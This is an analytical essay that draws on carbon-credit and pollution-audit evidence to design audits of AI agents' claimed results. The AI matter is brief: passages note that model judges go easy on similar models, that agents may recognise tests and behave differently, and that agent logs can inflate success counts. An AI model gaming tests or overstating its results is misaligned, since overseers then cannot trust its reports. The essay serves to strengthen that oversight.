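### Setting the period, the re-checks and the payments

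The parties should first choose how long a result has to last, based on what the buyer needs it for. A reply about a delivery has to stay correct until the parcel arrives, and a software repair has to keep working perhaps until the program has had two new releases. This period is only for results that worked at first, because the check at completion should catch false claims about results that never existed.

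The auditor then sets the dates of the re-checks in advance. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week. Xia and Miller also found that corrections were most frequent in the first few weeks, but continued after that. For software, re-checks after 7, 30 and 180 days would be reasonable, with an extra one whenever a shared service or the model changes. Each re-check should use a random sample. If 14 of 200 sampled repairs have failed, the best estimate for all 1,000 is 70, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40 to 115. The auditor should also record the cause of each failure, because if all 14 share one cause, many more may follow.

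Next, the buyer holds back part of the payment. At £10 a repair, the 1,000 repairs cost £10,000. The buyer could pay £6,650 after the first check and keep £3,350 to cover a failure of the payment service. Once the service has made its next planned change without breaking anything, the buyer releases £2,710 and keeps the remaining £640, enough to cover 64 failures, until day 180. If the service could still fail after that, the supplier would have to stay liable or buy insurance. An independent third party should hold the retained money in case either company goes bankrupt.

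This arrangement avoids the weakness that Balmford and colleagues see in buffer pools, because the supplier gets the rest of the money only if its own repairs last. It is harder on small suppliers, though, who have to wait for a third of their income. Some may prefer to pay into a common reserve with others, but they should first check that the members don't all use the same model. A company deciding how much autonomy to give an agent, rather than whether to pay a supplier, can similarly keep its reviewers until the agent's results have passed the 30-day check.

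Finally, the contract has to name who reports a reversal and by when. The supplier loses money with every failure it reports, so the buyer's own staff should be able to report one too. Five working days is enough for most software, because it doesn't need the kind of field survey that follows a forest fire. The parties should deduct an estimate of the loss from the reserve, effective the day someone notices the failure, and correct it when they know the full amount. If the deadline passes without a report, the deduction should be the largest plausible loss, so that nobody gains by waiting.

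## Choosing, paying and checking the verifier

Every check so far works only if someone carries it out honestly and carefully. In the carbon market, the project's developer normally chooses and pays the firm that does the checking. The supplier of an AI agent has the same advantage if it picks the model that grades the agent's work. Either kind of verifier can approve too much, even when it is competent and nobody intends to deceive.

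### What 305 audits let through

Giles and Coglianese (2025) argued in *Science* that auditors can't guarantee the quality of carbon credits. They looked at 95 Verra projects already known to have claimed too many credits for protecting forests, changing how farmers grow rice, or handing out efficient cookstoves. These projects had gone through 305 audits in total. Of the 33 auditing firms then registered with Verra, 21 had taken part in at least one of these audits, according to replies to critics that REDD-Monitor reprinted in *Caveat emptor*. Giles and Coglianese think the involvement of so many firms points to a fault in the arrangement itself, rather than to a few careless firms that Verra could have removed.

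Verra replied that the researchers had picked the 95 projects out of 2,485 registered ones because they knew those projects had overstated their credits. Some of the cases involve alleged fraud by a cookstove company's former chief executive, which Verra doesn't regard as a failure of auditing. Verra had also suspended four auditors involved in 37 rice projects. In its own first review of the list, Verra found that four firms were responsible for most of the validations with problems.

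Both accounts can be true, since four of the 21 firms could have given most of the approvals. But neither count shows which firms audit badly. A firm that does 40% of all audits would have audited about 40% of the failures even if it were no worse than the others.

The study shows that repeated audits, followed by a review by Verra's own staff, failed to stop these 95 cases. It can't show how often audits fail, because every project in it was a known failure, and Giles and Coglianese say they didn't intend the sample to be representative. Verra's figure of less than 4% of projects would be a failure rate only if the other 2,390 projects were sound, but most of the forest projects that researchers have evaluated had claimed too much. To measure the failure rate, someone would have to take a random sample of audited projects, including those the auditors rejected, and estimate their effects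 again.

### Following the rules and using judgement

Even a faultless audit can approve a wrong number, because the auditor mainly checks whether the project followed the programme's rules. The climate lawyer and economist Danny Cullenward told the news site Drilled that when the rules are weak, verification is effectively window dressing. The auditors' trade association similarly argued in its own defence that issuing credits is the programme operator's responsibility. Most of the excess in forest credits came from baselines that the rules allowed, so making auditors more independent would probably have removed only part of it.

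They would have removed some, though, because the rules leave a lot to auditors' judgement. Giles counted over 100 such judgements in a single audit, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025). If ten of those judgements each raise the claim by 3%, the total is 34% too high, though no single decision looks unreasonable.

An auditor has good reason to be generous to the developer that hires it. Giles told Drilled that no developer would rehire a firm that had rejected 80% of a project's credits. Auditors may also favour their clients without noticing, since people tend to read ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them. Verra answers that in nearly every industry, whoever wants a certificate pays for the audit, and that good oversight matters more than who pays. Since 2024 it has scored auditors on consistency and accuracy, and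 it can suspend those that do badly.

Verra is right that the arrangement is common, but in at least one place where researchers tested it, it worked very badly.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants reported paying about 24,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

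Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years. The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Of these, 240 went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, chosen at random, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
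- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

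Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point. "Just under the limit" means 75% to 100% of the limit.

| Measure | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
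| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of readings for particulates (fine dust and soot in the air) were within the limit. In the re-checks, 59% were above it. Auditors had mostly placed the false readings just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the second row of the table shows that some auditors were still distorting their figures.

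Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported fewer readings within the limit when the researchers assigned them than when the plant hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from better firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator is most likely to close. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real. The effect on pollution is therefore much less certain than the effect on auditors' honesty.

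### Which part of the package worked

The trial can't show which part of the new scheme worked, because every plant in the scheme got the whole package. The trial had too few plants to test each part separately. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at these plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the pay helped. But it began for everyone at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise.

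Duflo and colleagues argue that the four changes depend on one another. An auditor could pocket a higher fee without doing better work if nobody re-checked it. Re-checks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. A company that copies only one of the changes may therefore get less than a quarter of the benefit, or none.

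More checking isn't always enough either. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which gives preliminary results from the same project, describes a second experiment in which retired staff of the regulator raised the number of official inspections from about two to about four a year. The regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps between an inspection and a penalty.

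The trial lasted only two years, and auditors and re-checkers might collude over a longer period. It also relied on measurements that a second person could repeat at the same chimney, which isn't possible for a carbon baseline. For judgements, the nearest equivalent is to give the same documents to a second auditor who hasn't seen the first one's answer, and see how often they disagree. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of auditor, though both could make the same mistake.

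### Choosing a grader for one agent

A supplier that picks its own grader can do what the plants did, at far lower cost. Suppose it runs four model judges over the same 1,000 closed enquiries, and they approve 720, 760, 810 and 880. A supplier free to choose among them will be tempted to bill for 880. If the buyer picks one of the four at random instead, the supplier can expect to bill for about 793 on average.

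The buyer should also ask whether the supplier used the same grader to train the agent. If it did, training has already rewarded the agent for whatever that grader scores highly, including wrong results. A grader that the supplier has never had access to is a better basis for payment.

A judge from the same family of models as the agent may also be too lenient. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. If both models misread an instruction in the same way, the judge will accept the wrong result, even if it doesn't recognise that a related model produced it.

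A judge that prefers its own work may be correct, because a strong model often does produce the better answer. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified preference from bias by using tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Much of the strong models' preference for their own answers was justified. But they still tended to prefer their own answer when it was wrong, though less so when they reasoned at length before judging.

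An auditor can test a particular judge in the same way, by comparing its approval rates only on claims already known to be false. Suppose the judge approves 120 of 400 false claims by agents from its own family (30%) and 72 of 400 by other agents (18%). The difference is 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 18. Comparing approval rates for all claims would not show this, because one group of agents may be more accurate than the other. The two sets of false claims should also be about equally hard to spot.

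Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a second opinion. If two judges each miss 30% of false claims and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% get past both. If they miss the same claims, 30% still get through, and the second judge adds cost without catching any more of them. A judge from another company is more likely to make different mistakes, but even unrelated models learn from much of the same text, so the auditor should measure how often the judges miss the same claims.

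A judge from the same model family as the agent can still be useful. In the robot tests by Bai and colleagues, a fresh copy of the agent's own model caught most of the agent's false claims using only the final camera images, so the evidence a judge is given may matter as much as which company made the judge.

Somebody also has to check the judge, and the random sample of claims that people redo can serve this purpose if it includes claims the judge rejected. The supplier shouldn't know which claims are in the sample, and the buyer should draw a new sample whenever the judge or the agent's model changes.

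### Licensed verifiers for AI developers

Lawmakers face the same choices over audits of the companies that build the models. These audits cover safety practices, such as how a company looks for dangerous capabilities and protects its models from theft. The retailer couldn't use them to check whether its agent really closed 8,000 enquiries. But the companies' safety claims affect how much autonomy people are willing to give agents, and outsiders can't easily check those claims because many of the details are confidential.

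In the leading American proposals, the state licenses independent verification organisations (IVOs) to do the checking. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea and takes no money from AI companies, sets it out in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government decides what outcomes it wants, and expert organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them. In Fathom's version, companies volunteer for verification and get clearer legal protection in return.

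The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their safety frameworks are good enough to control catastrophic risks. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

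The bill also requires a simpler yearly audit, which applies to smaller developers too. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says the IVO judges whether a company's framework is adequate, while the yearly auditor certifies that the company follows it. Carbon auditors mostly check that projects follow the rules, and the trouble with early forest credits was that hardly anyone judged well whether the rules were adequate.

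| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Requires the largest developers to retain a licensed IVO | Before a House committee in September 2026 |
| Connecticut's AI law | Lets the state approve up to five IVOs in a pilot; certification helps a company in court but isn't a full shield | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| California's SB 813 | Would have shielded developers from liability if they met an accredited body's standards | Failed in 2026 |
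| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires independent third-party audits | Passed by the legislature by June 2026 |

The state entries come from AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* and, for Illinois, IAPP's *A view from DC*. The federal bill was introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

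### Who would choose and pay them

AI Frontiers objects that under these proposals, AI developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, as carbon project developers do. Verifiers would then compete for clients who want to pass.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. The bill would bar a developer and its yearly auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result. For IVOs, the Department of Commerce would write the rules on conflicts of interest. The department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. It could also order another assessment to check the first, the bill's closest equivalent to Gujarat's re-checks.

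The bill's text doesn't assign verifiers to developers or pay verifiers from a common pool. Even if a verifier's fee doesn't depend on this year's verdict, the developer can consider that verdict when deciding whom to hire next year. Gujarat's auditors also risked losing their licence if they filed false reports, and that didn't keep them honest. The threat would be stronger here if the department repeated assessments often and at random, but the bill allows it to repeat them only when it thinks this is necessary.

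A licensed IVO would also be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might take on the work, since one lawsuit could ruin them. But with this immunity, the main penalty for careless work would be losing the licence.

Independence wouldn't make the assessments accurate, either. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends. An audit's value also depends on what the auditor could see. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would have to describe in its report any important limits on its access. A buyer of agents should ask its verifier to do the same.

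### Making insurers pay for mistakes

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to examine the developer carefully, whereas a verifier keeps its fee whatever happens later.

Insurance could also create demand for audits. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), Miles Brundage, who founded an institute to promote independent audits, suggests that insurers, investors or large corporate customers might insist on them. His institute's funders include an AI insurance company and current and former employees of leading AI developers.

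An insurer has a financial incentive to prevent only the losses its policy covers. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion in damage, and its policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $10 million. It has no financial reason to spend $50 million on an inspection that would remove the danger, although the inspection would be well worth it to everyone else. Insurers also have few past catastrophes on which to base a premium.

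For agents that do routine work, insurers would soon have plenty of failures to learn from, and most losses would fall well below the policy limit. Ordinary liability insurance still wouldn't do much about inflated counts. It pays only when somebody suffers a loss and makes a claim, and a customer whose enquiry the agent closed without helping usually leaves instead. To cover inflated counts, the supplier would need a policy that guarantees the count and refunds the buyer if a later check finds fewer results. The insurer would then want an accurate count, because it would pay for the error.

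### When the agent can recognise a test

Unlike a forest, the people who run a factory can tell when an auditor is visiting. Factory operators in Gujarat arranged their auditors' visits in advance, so they could have turned on their pollution controls for the day and turned them off afterwards. The re-checks were unannounced, which left less room for this.

AI models can show signs of recognising a test, such as a remark in their reasoning that a task looks artificial. These signs don't prove that the models behave differently in tests, but an auditor who sees good behaviour only in obvious tests can't rule that out. Unannounced checks on ordinary work should therefore count for more.

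Suppose an agent issues wrong refunds in 1% of 500 test cases, and people who redo 500 of its real refunds find errors in 4%. The confidence intervals are roughly 0.4% to 2.3% and 2.6% to 6.1%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may have noticed it was being tested, or real customers may write less clearly than the invented ones. Either way, 4% is the better estimate for the buyer's own shop.

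The safest check is on work the agent has already finished. Nothing in the task can reveal the check, because the auditor chooses which cases to examine only afterwards. The agent may learn from its instructions that checks happen, just as Gujarat's auditors knew that somebody would re-check one reading in five. That does no harm as long as the agent can't tell which cases will be checked.

The auditor still needs tests for dangers that are too rare or too serious to wait for in ordinary work. These tests should use the same tools, instructions and kinds of records as the real job. A clean result then gives some reassurance, but less than a clean result from real work.

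### A procedure for verifiers

The Gujarat package can be adapted to agents, although nobody seems to have tested it there. It needs an organiser that doesn't gain from a high count, which could be a regulator, an association of buyers or, for a single company, a department that didn't buy the agent. Buyers can have conflicts of interest too. Drilled describes Isometric, a carbon registry that selects and pays auditors itself and gets its income from buyers. Developers therefore don't choose or pay their auditors, but a buyer who wants to announce large reductions may still prefer a generous count. The manager who chose the retailer's agent may prefer one for the same reason.

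The organiser draws up a list of qualified verifiers and assigns one to each supplier at random. The supplier can object to a verifier that works for a competitor, but can't pick the replacement. Complicated systems take time to learn, so an assignment might last two or three years. The organiser should fix its length at the start, so that a verifier can't lose the assignment early for giving a severe verdict.

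Suppliers and buyers then pay into a common pool, which pays each verifier a flat fee for the claims it examines, whatever the verdict. The fee has to cover proper work and leave some profit. Suppose skipping the work would save a verifier £3,000, the organiser re-checks 20% of audits, and a re-check has an 80% chance of exposing a skipped one. The chance of getting caught is then 16%, so the penalty has to exceed £3,000 ÷ 0.16 = £18,750. If the only penalty is removal from the list and each audit earns £1,000 in profit, the verifier needs to expect at least 19 more audits, or skipping the work will pay. If it expects fewer, the organiser has to re-check more often, raise the fee or add a fine.

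The re-checkers work from the original evidence without seeing the first verdict. They should come from organisations that never compete for the same audits, like the engineering colleges used in Gujarat, and the organiser should change them from time to time to make collusion harder. They have to examine rejected claims as well as approved ones. Otherwise a verifier could protect its record by rejecting anything doubtful, and the supplier would lose payment for good work.

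Finally, the organiser publishes each verifier's error rates. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and researchers, has proposed public registers of AI assurance providers and publication of disciplinary outcomes. Buyers would learn more from error rates, which also cover firms that nobody has disciplined. Suppose re-checkers redo 150 of a verifier's approvals and find 6 wrong, and redo 50 of its rejections and find 5 wrong. Its estimated error rates are 4% for approvals (95% confidence interval about 2% to 9%) and 10% for rejections (about 4% to 21%). A rival with a 6% error rate on approvals may be no worse, so the organiser should publish the intervals too.

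Random assignment makes these rates fair to compare, because over time every verifier gets a similar mix of easy and difficult suppliers. If suppliers chose their own verifiers, a verifier with honest clients could have an excellent record even if it were bad at catching false claims.

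## A complete audit worked through with numbers

In this invented example, a broadband company uses an AI agent to help customers fix faulty connections. In one month the agent handles 10,000 requests and logs every one as resolved. The company pays $0.99 per resolution, the price Sher gives for Intercom's agent in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, so the bill is $9,900. All the other figures about the company are made up.

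During the month, the company's software sent 1,000 randomly chosen requests to the old chatbot that the agent had replaced. The customers who made these requests are the auditor's holdout. A week after each request, the auditor tests the connections of the holdout customers and of 1,000 customers drawn at random from the agent's 10,000. The connection works for 88% of the agent's sampled customers and 60% of the holdout.

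### From 10,000 resolved requests to 1,980

The agent's effect is 88 − 60 = 28 percentage points. Both rates come from samples, so the auditor works out the standard error of the difference:

√(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0186

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × 0.0186 = 0.036 on either side, so the effect is 28 points, give or take 3.6.

The test shows that a connection works, but not who repaired it. According to the call centre's records, its staff made the repair for 9% of the agent's customers and 3% of the holdout. The agent had told many customers to phone, while the old chatbot often left them with no advice. The call centre therefore accounts for 6 of the 28 points (9 minus 3), which leaves 22.

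Some faults will come back. The company holds back 10% of the credit until it knows how many, and 19.8 points remain.

| Step | Share of requests | Out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log | 100% | 10,000 |
| Connections that worked a week later | 88% | 8,800 |
| Minus the 60% that worked without the agent | 28% | 2,800 |
| Minus the call centre's extra repairs | 22% | 2,200 |
| Minus the 10% held back | 19.8% | 1,980 |

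The claim is about five times the credited result. Probst and colleagues found that less than 16% of carbon credits were real, a ratio above 6. The two ratios are close only because of the figures chosen for this example.

Using the lower end of the interval gives (24.4 − 6) × 0.9 = 16.5 points, or about 1,650 requests. This treats the 6 points as exact, although they come from the same samples. The auditor could instead directly compare the share of customers whose connections worked without the call centre's help, which was 79%, with the equivalent 57% in the holdout. The interval would then be ±4.0 points, and the lower figure would be about 1,620 requests.

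The company paid $9,900 for 1,980 extra repairs, or $5 each. If an extra repair is worth $7 to the company, the agent is still a good purchase. But a buyer who relied on the log would think each repair had cost 99 cents.

### Which error matters most

The table shows what happens when one step goes wrong and the others stay the same.

| Error | Requests credited | Compared with 1,980 |
|---|---|---|
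| Nothing held back | 2,200 | 1.1 times |
| No deduction for the call centre's repairs | 2,520 | 1.3 times |
| Silence counts as success for the agent | 3,060 | 1.5 times |
| The supplier picks the comparison | 3,330 | 1.7 times |
| No holdout | 7,380 | 3.7 times |

In the fourth row, the supplier compares the agent with the old chatbot's worst month of the past year, when storms damaged the lines and only 45% of customers got a working connection. The company could just as selectively choose the old chatbot's best month, when the rate was 66%, which would cut the credit to 1,440.

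Dropping the holdout causes by far the largest error. Each percentage point is worth 90 credited requests, so an auditor who has no holdout and fails to subtract 60 points over-credits 5,400 requests. The ranking would change if the old chatbot had left only 10% of customers with a working connection. The correct credit would then be 6,480, and leaving out the holdout would overstate it by 14%, at 7,380. Counting silence as success would be slightly worse, at 7,560. A buyer can't tell from a supplier's own success rate which situation they are in. Intercom reports that its agent resolves 67% of conversations on average, but not how many of those customers would have managed without it.

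The third row assumes that only the agent benefits from the loose definition. If silence counts for both groups, and 95% of the old chatbot's customers also go quiet, the agent seems to add only 5 points. After the 6-point deduction for the call centre, it earns nothing, so a bad definition can also leave an honest supplier underpaid.

### Best estimate or cautious lower bound

The company could pay for 1,980 repairs or for 1,650. Paying for the best estimate gives honest suppliers the right amount on average but gives them no reason to fund a larger sample. It also rewards luck, because half of all audits of an agent with no effect will produce an estimate above zero.

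Some carbon registries issue fewer credits when the estimate is more uncertain. *What soil carbon certificates are missing* (Brown, 2026) describes how Isometric issues soil carbon credits at the 30th percentile of the estimated range, so the true figure is probably higher. If that percentile is below zero, the project gets no credits. ERS's *Uncertainty & Conservativeness* describes a stricter rule that uses the lower end of the 95% interval. An agent with no effect would earn credit in 30% of audits under the first rule and 2.5% under the second.

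The next table applies each rule to the broadband company, with different numbers of customers tested.

| Customers tested in each group | Interval | Best estimate | 30th percentile | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±11.5 points | 1,980 | 1,700 | 940 |
| 1,000 | ±3.6 points | 1,980 | 1,890 | 1,650 |
| 4,000 | ±1.8 points | 1,980 | 1,940 | 1,820 |

Under the strictest rule, an honest supplier loses 17% of its credit if each group has 1,000 customers and more than half if each has 100. Suppose the contract pays $5 per credited repair, one audit sets the rate for a year, and each test costs $3. Increasing each group from 100 to 1,000 customers costs the supplier $5,400 and earns it another $42,600. Increasing each group from 1,000 to 4,000 costs another $18,000 but earns only $10,200 more, so the supplier will stop before reaching 4,000.

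Many carbon programmes use much smaller deductions. *Embracing imperfection* (Cabiyo and Field, 2025) notes that the deduction is often a flat 10% or less. *REDD+ Uncertainty Training* describes a scale that deducts 12% when the uncertainty is 60% to 100% of the estimate, and never more than 15%. Suppose another agent raises the share of working connections from 60% to 65%, with an interval of ±4.2 points. The uncertainty is about 85% of the effect, so the scale would deduct 12% and credit 4.4 points, even though the interval includes effects as small as 0.8 points.

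It also matters which uncertainty a programme measures. Yanai (2020) compared three programmes that pay for reduced deforestation. ART TREES based its deduction on the uncertainty in emissions before and during the crediting period, while the other two used the uncertainty in the reduction itself. The uncertainty in the reduction is the better model for checking an agent's claim. In the example above, each rate is accurate to within about 5% of its value, but the difference between them could be almost entirely noise.

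Even the strictest deduction can't correct for a missing baseline. Without a holdout, the broadband company would know the agent's 88% to within 2 points, but its cautious lower figure would still be 7,200 requests, 3.6 times the right answer. *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard* (Schneider, Lauer and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar fault in the draft rules of ART TREES, which credits whole countries and states. The deduction covers some fairly small measurement errors but leaves out the largest uncertainty, the assumption that past emissions would have continued. The rules also seem to shrink the deduction by more than two-thirds. Schneider and colleagues want the programme to count every source of uncertainty, at a confidence level of 90% or 95%.

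A cautious rule also gives the claimant a reason to make the data look more precise than they are. Isometric forbids developers from leaving out a study on the grounds that it would widen the range. ICVCM (2026) approved ART TREES credits for carbon that forests remove from the air only on the condition that auditors check key figures against other credible sources. An auditor checking an agent's results should similarly confirm that nobody removed awkward cases before calculating the interval.

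Cabiyo and Field propose a compromise in which a programme issues a cautious number of credits first and releases more as the uncertainty falls. Under this scheme, the broadband company would pay for 1,650 repairs in the first month. If it ran the same test for four months and the rates held, it would have 4,000 customers in each group. The lower figure would rise to 1,820 a month, and the company would pay the supplier for an extra 170 repairs for each of the earlier months. Honest suppliers recover part of the deduction, but they have to wait, their income is harder to predict, and somebody has to keep testing.

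Cabiyo and Field warn that this works for random error but not for deep, one-sided bias, which the programme has to fix first. They also point out that registries usually earn a fee per credit, which gives them a reason to avoid corrections that lower the number of credits.

### A standard rate for everyone

Testing each claim separately is expensive, and a pass-or-fail verdict is crude. Newlin and Moffa (2025) object in *Partial Additionality* that a power project that earns most of its money from electricity can pass an additionality test and then receive credits for all its emissions reductions. They would discount those credits. But the share of a project's funding that comes from credits isn't the same as the share of its reductions that is additional. If a dam needs only another 5% of its budget to go ahead, and credits supply it, all of its reductions may be additional.

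*An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets* (Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead estimating what share of a whole category of projects is additional. Every project on an approved list would qualify automatically but receive only part of its credits. The researchers tested this in a simulation modelled on 1,614 Chinese wind farms. A project counted as additional if its return was below 8% without credits and above 8% with them. The researchers assumed that half the projects were additional and that developers understated their returns to pass the test.

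Giving every project half its credits increased real reductions by about 10,000 tonnes a year per project compared with case-by-case tests by a lenient and error-prone regulator. The value of credits traded fell by about $486,000. Case-by-case tests did better only if the regulator was accurate and unbiased and the standard rate was far from the true additional share. The simulation covers one kind of project, and its assumption about additionality comes from research in India, so it is stronger evidence for the reasoning than for the specific figures.

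The standard rate can give honest claimants too little credit. In the simulation, some projects that were truly additional became unprofitable on half credit. Suppose three suppliers' agents have true additional shares of 5%, 20% and 35%, and buyers credit each supplier with 20% of its claims. The first supplier gets four times the credit it deserves, while the third gets 57% of what it deserves and may leave the market. Buyers save the cost of a holdout for each supplier, and suppliers can no longer manipulate the comparison. However, suppliers can still inflate the number of claims, so someone has to keep checking a sample of them.

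The approved list also has to be accurate. ART TREES automatically treats credits from countries with a lot of forest and little deforestation as additional, because it assumes clearing would otherwise increase. Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which deforestation fell below its historical rate in 43% of 310 such jurisdictions. An industry-wide rate for agents would also go out of date as help pages and older chatbots improve.

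Partial credit does reduce the reward for barely passing a test. Ruan and colleagues point out that sharp thresholds encourage people to adjust their figures until they qualify. Isometric's rule on harvests has such a threshold. If a soil project reduces crop yields by less than 3%, Isometric deducts nothing for food production that moves elsewhere, but from 3% upwards it counts the whole decline. Brown argues that this discourages projects from getting close to the limit. It also means a project can gain a lot by reporting 2.9% instead of 3.0%. Pollution limits in Gujarat created a similar incentive, and auditors there placed false readings just below them.

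### Paying in advance, or paying for the work itself

Paying only after verification protects the buyer, but it can prevent the work from being done if the claimant needs money to do it. Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Money (Not) to Burn*, ran a randomised trial of payments to farmers in the Indian state of Punjab who cleared their rice fields without burning the straw. The trial covered 171 villages, according to VoxDev's *Reducing air pollution* (2023). Some farmers were offered 800 or 1,600 rupees an acre after an inspection. Others were offered 800 rupees, with 200 or 400 of it paid in advance and theirs to keep even if they burned the straw.

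About 72% of farmers signed up whether or not the contract included an advance. Contracts that paid only after inspection had no detectable effect on burning, even at 1,600 rupees, while contracts with an advance reduced burning by 8 to 11.5 percentage points. Some farmers took the advance and burned their fields anyway, but the benefit to public health was still far greater than the cost.

These farmers needed cash to hire machinery and may not have trusted the promise of later payment. A large software supplier has neither problem, so the result supports offering advances mainly to small suppliers with high starting costs. An advance doesn't reduce the cost of the final audit, but it limits what a dishonest supplier can gain without delivering anything. If the broadband company expects to pay $9,900 and advances a quarter, a supplier that achieves nothing can keep at most $2,475.

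The company could also pay for effort, for example with a flat monthly fee. The supplier then has no financial reason to inflate the month's count, and the company doesn't need a holdout to calculate the bill. But the supplier earns nothing extra for a better agent until the contract comes up for renewal. A fee for each conversation is riskier, because the supplier earns more if its agent splits one problem into three conversations. Paying for effort can also fail to produce results. India had subsidised machines for removing straw before the Punjab trial, but burning had not fallen much.

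### When a full audit costs too much

The broadband company's audit needs 2,000 connection tests, which cost $6,000. The holdout adds only $550. By sending 1,000 customers to the old chatbot, the company gives up about 220 extra repairs, worth $1,540, but saves $990 in fees. The total is $6,550, about two-thirds of the monthly bill, so it would make little sense to repeat the audit every month just to settle the invoice.

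An audit before a year-long contract is different, because the result could change the company's decision. Suppose the company expects 120,000 requests a year, which would cost $118,800, and values each extra repair at $7. If 20% of the requests lead to extra repairs, it gains $49,200. If only 5% do, it loses $76,800. The company thinks the 20% figure has a 60% chance of being right.

Without an audit, the expected loss is $1,200, so the company should turn the agent down. With a reliable audit, it can sign only in the good case, for an expected gain of 0.6 × $49,200 = $29,520. The audit is therefore worth several times its cost.

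For a company with a tenth as many requests, the same audit is worth only $2,952. It still costs about $6,550, because the auditor must test about as many customers to get the same precision. Such a company would do better to use a larger company's audit of the same agent, with a substantial deduction for the differences between the two companies. Schneider and colleagues similarly suggest that carbon programmes could set default uncertainties and let participants submit better estimates if they have them.

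A large company can also skip the audit if no plausible result would change its decision. If each extra repair were worth $25, the agent would pay for itself even at 5%, and the audit would help only in negotiating the price. But a company that plans to cut call centre jobs because of the agent should do the full audit, however small the bill is, and base the cuts on the cautious figure.

If buyers skip some audits, suppliers may learn which claims they can safely inflate. Since November 2024, Verra has sorted projects into low, medium and high risk to decide where to focus its reviews, and according to Ruan and colleagues it keeps the risk factors confidential. An association of small buyers could also sort claims by confidential risk factors, audit a few low-risk claims at random, and share the cost among its members.
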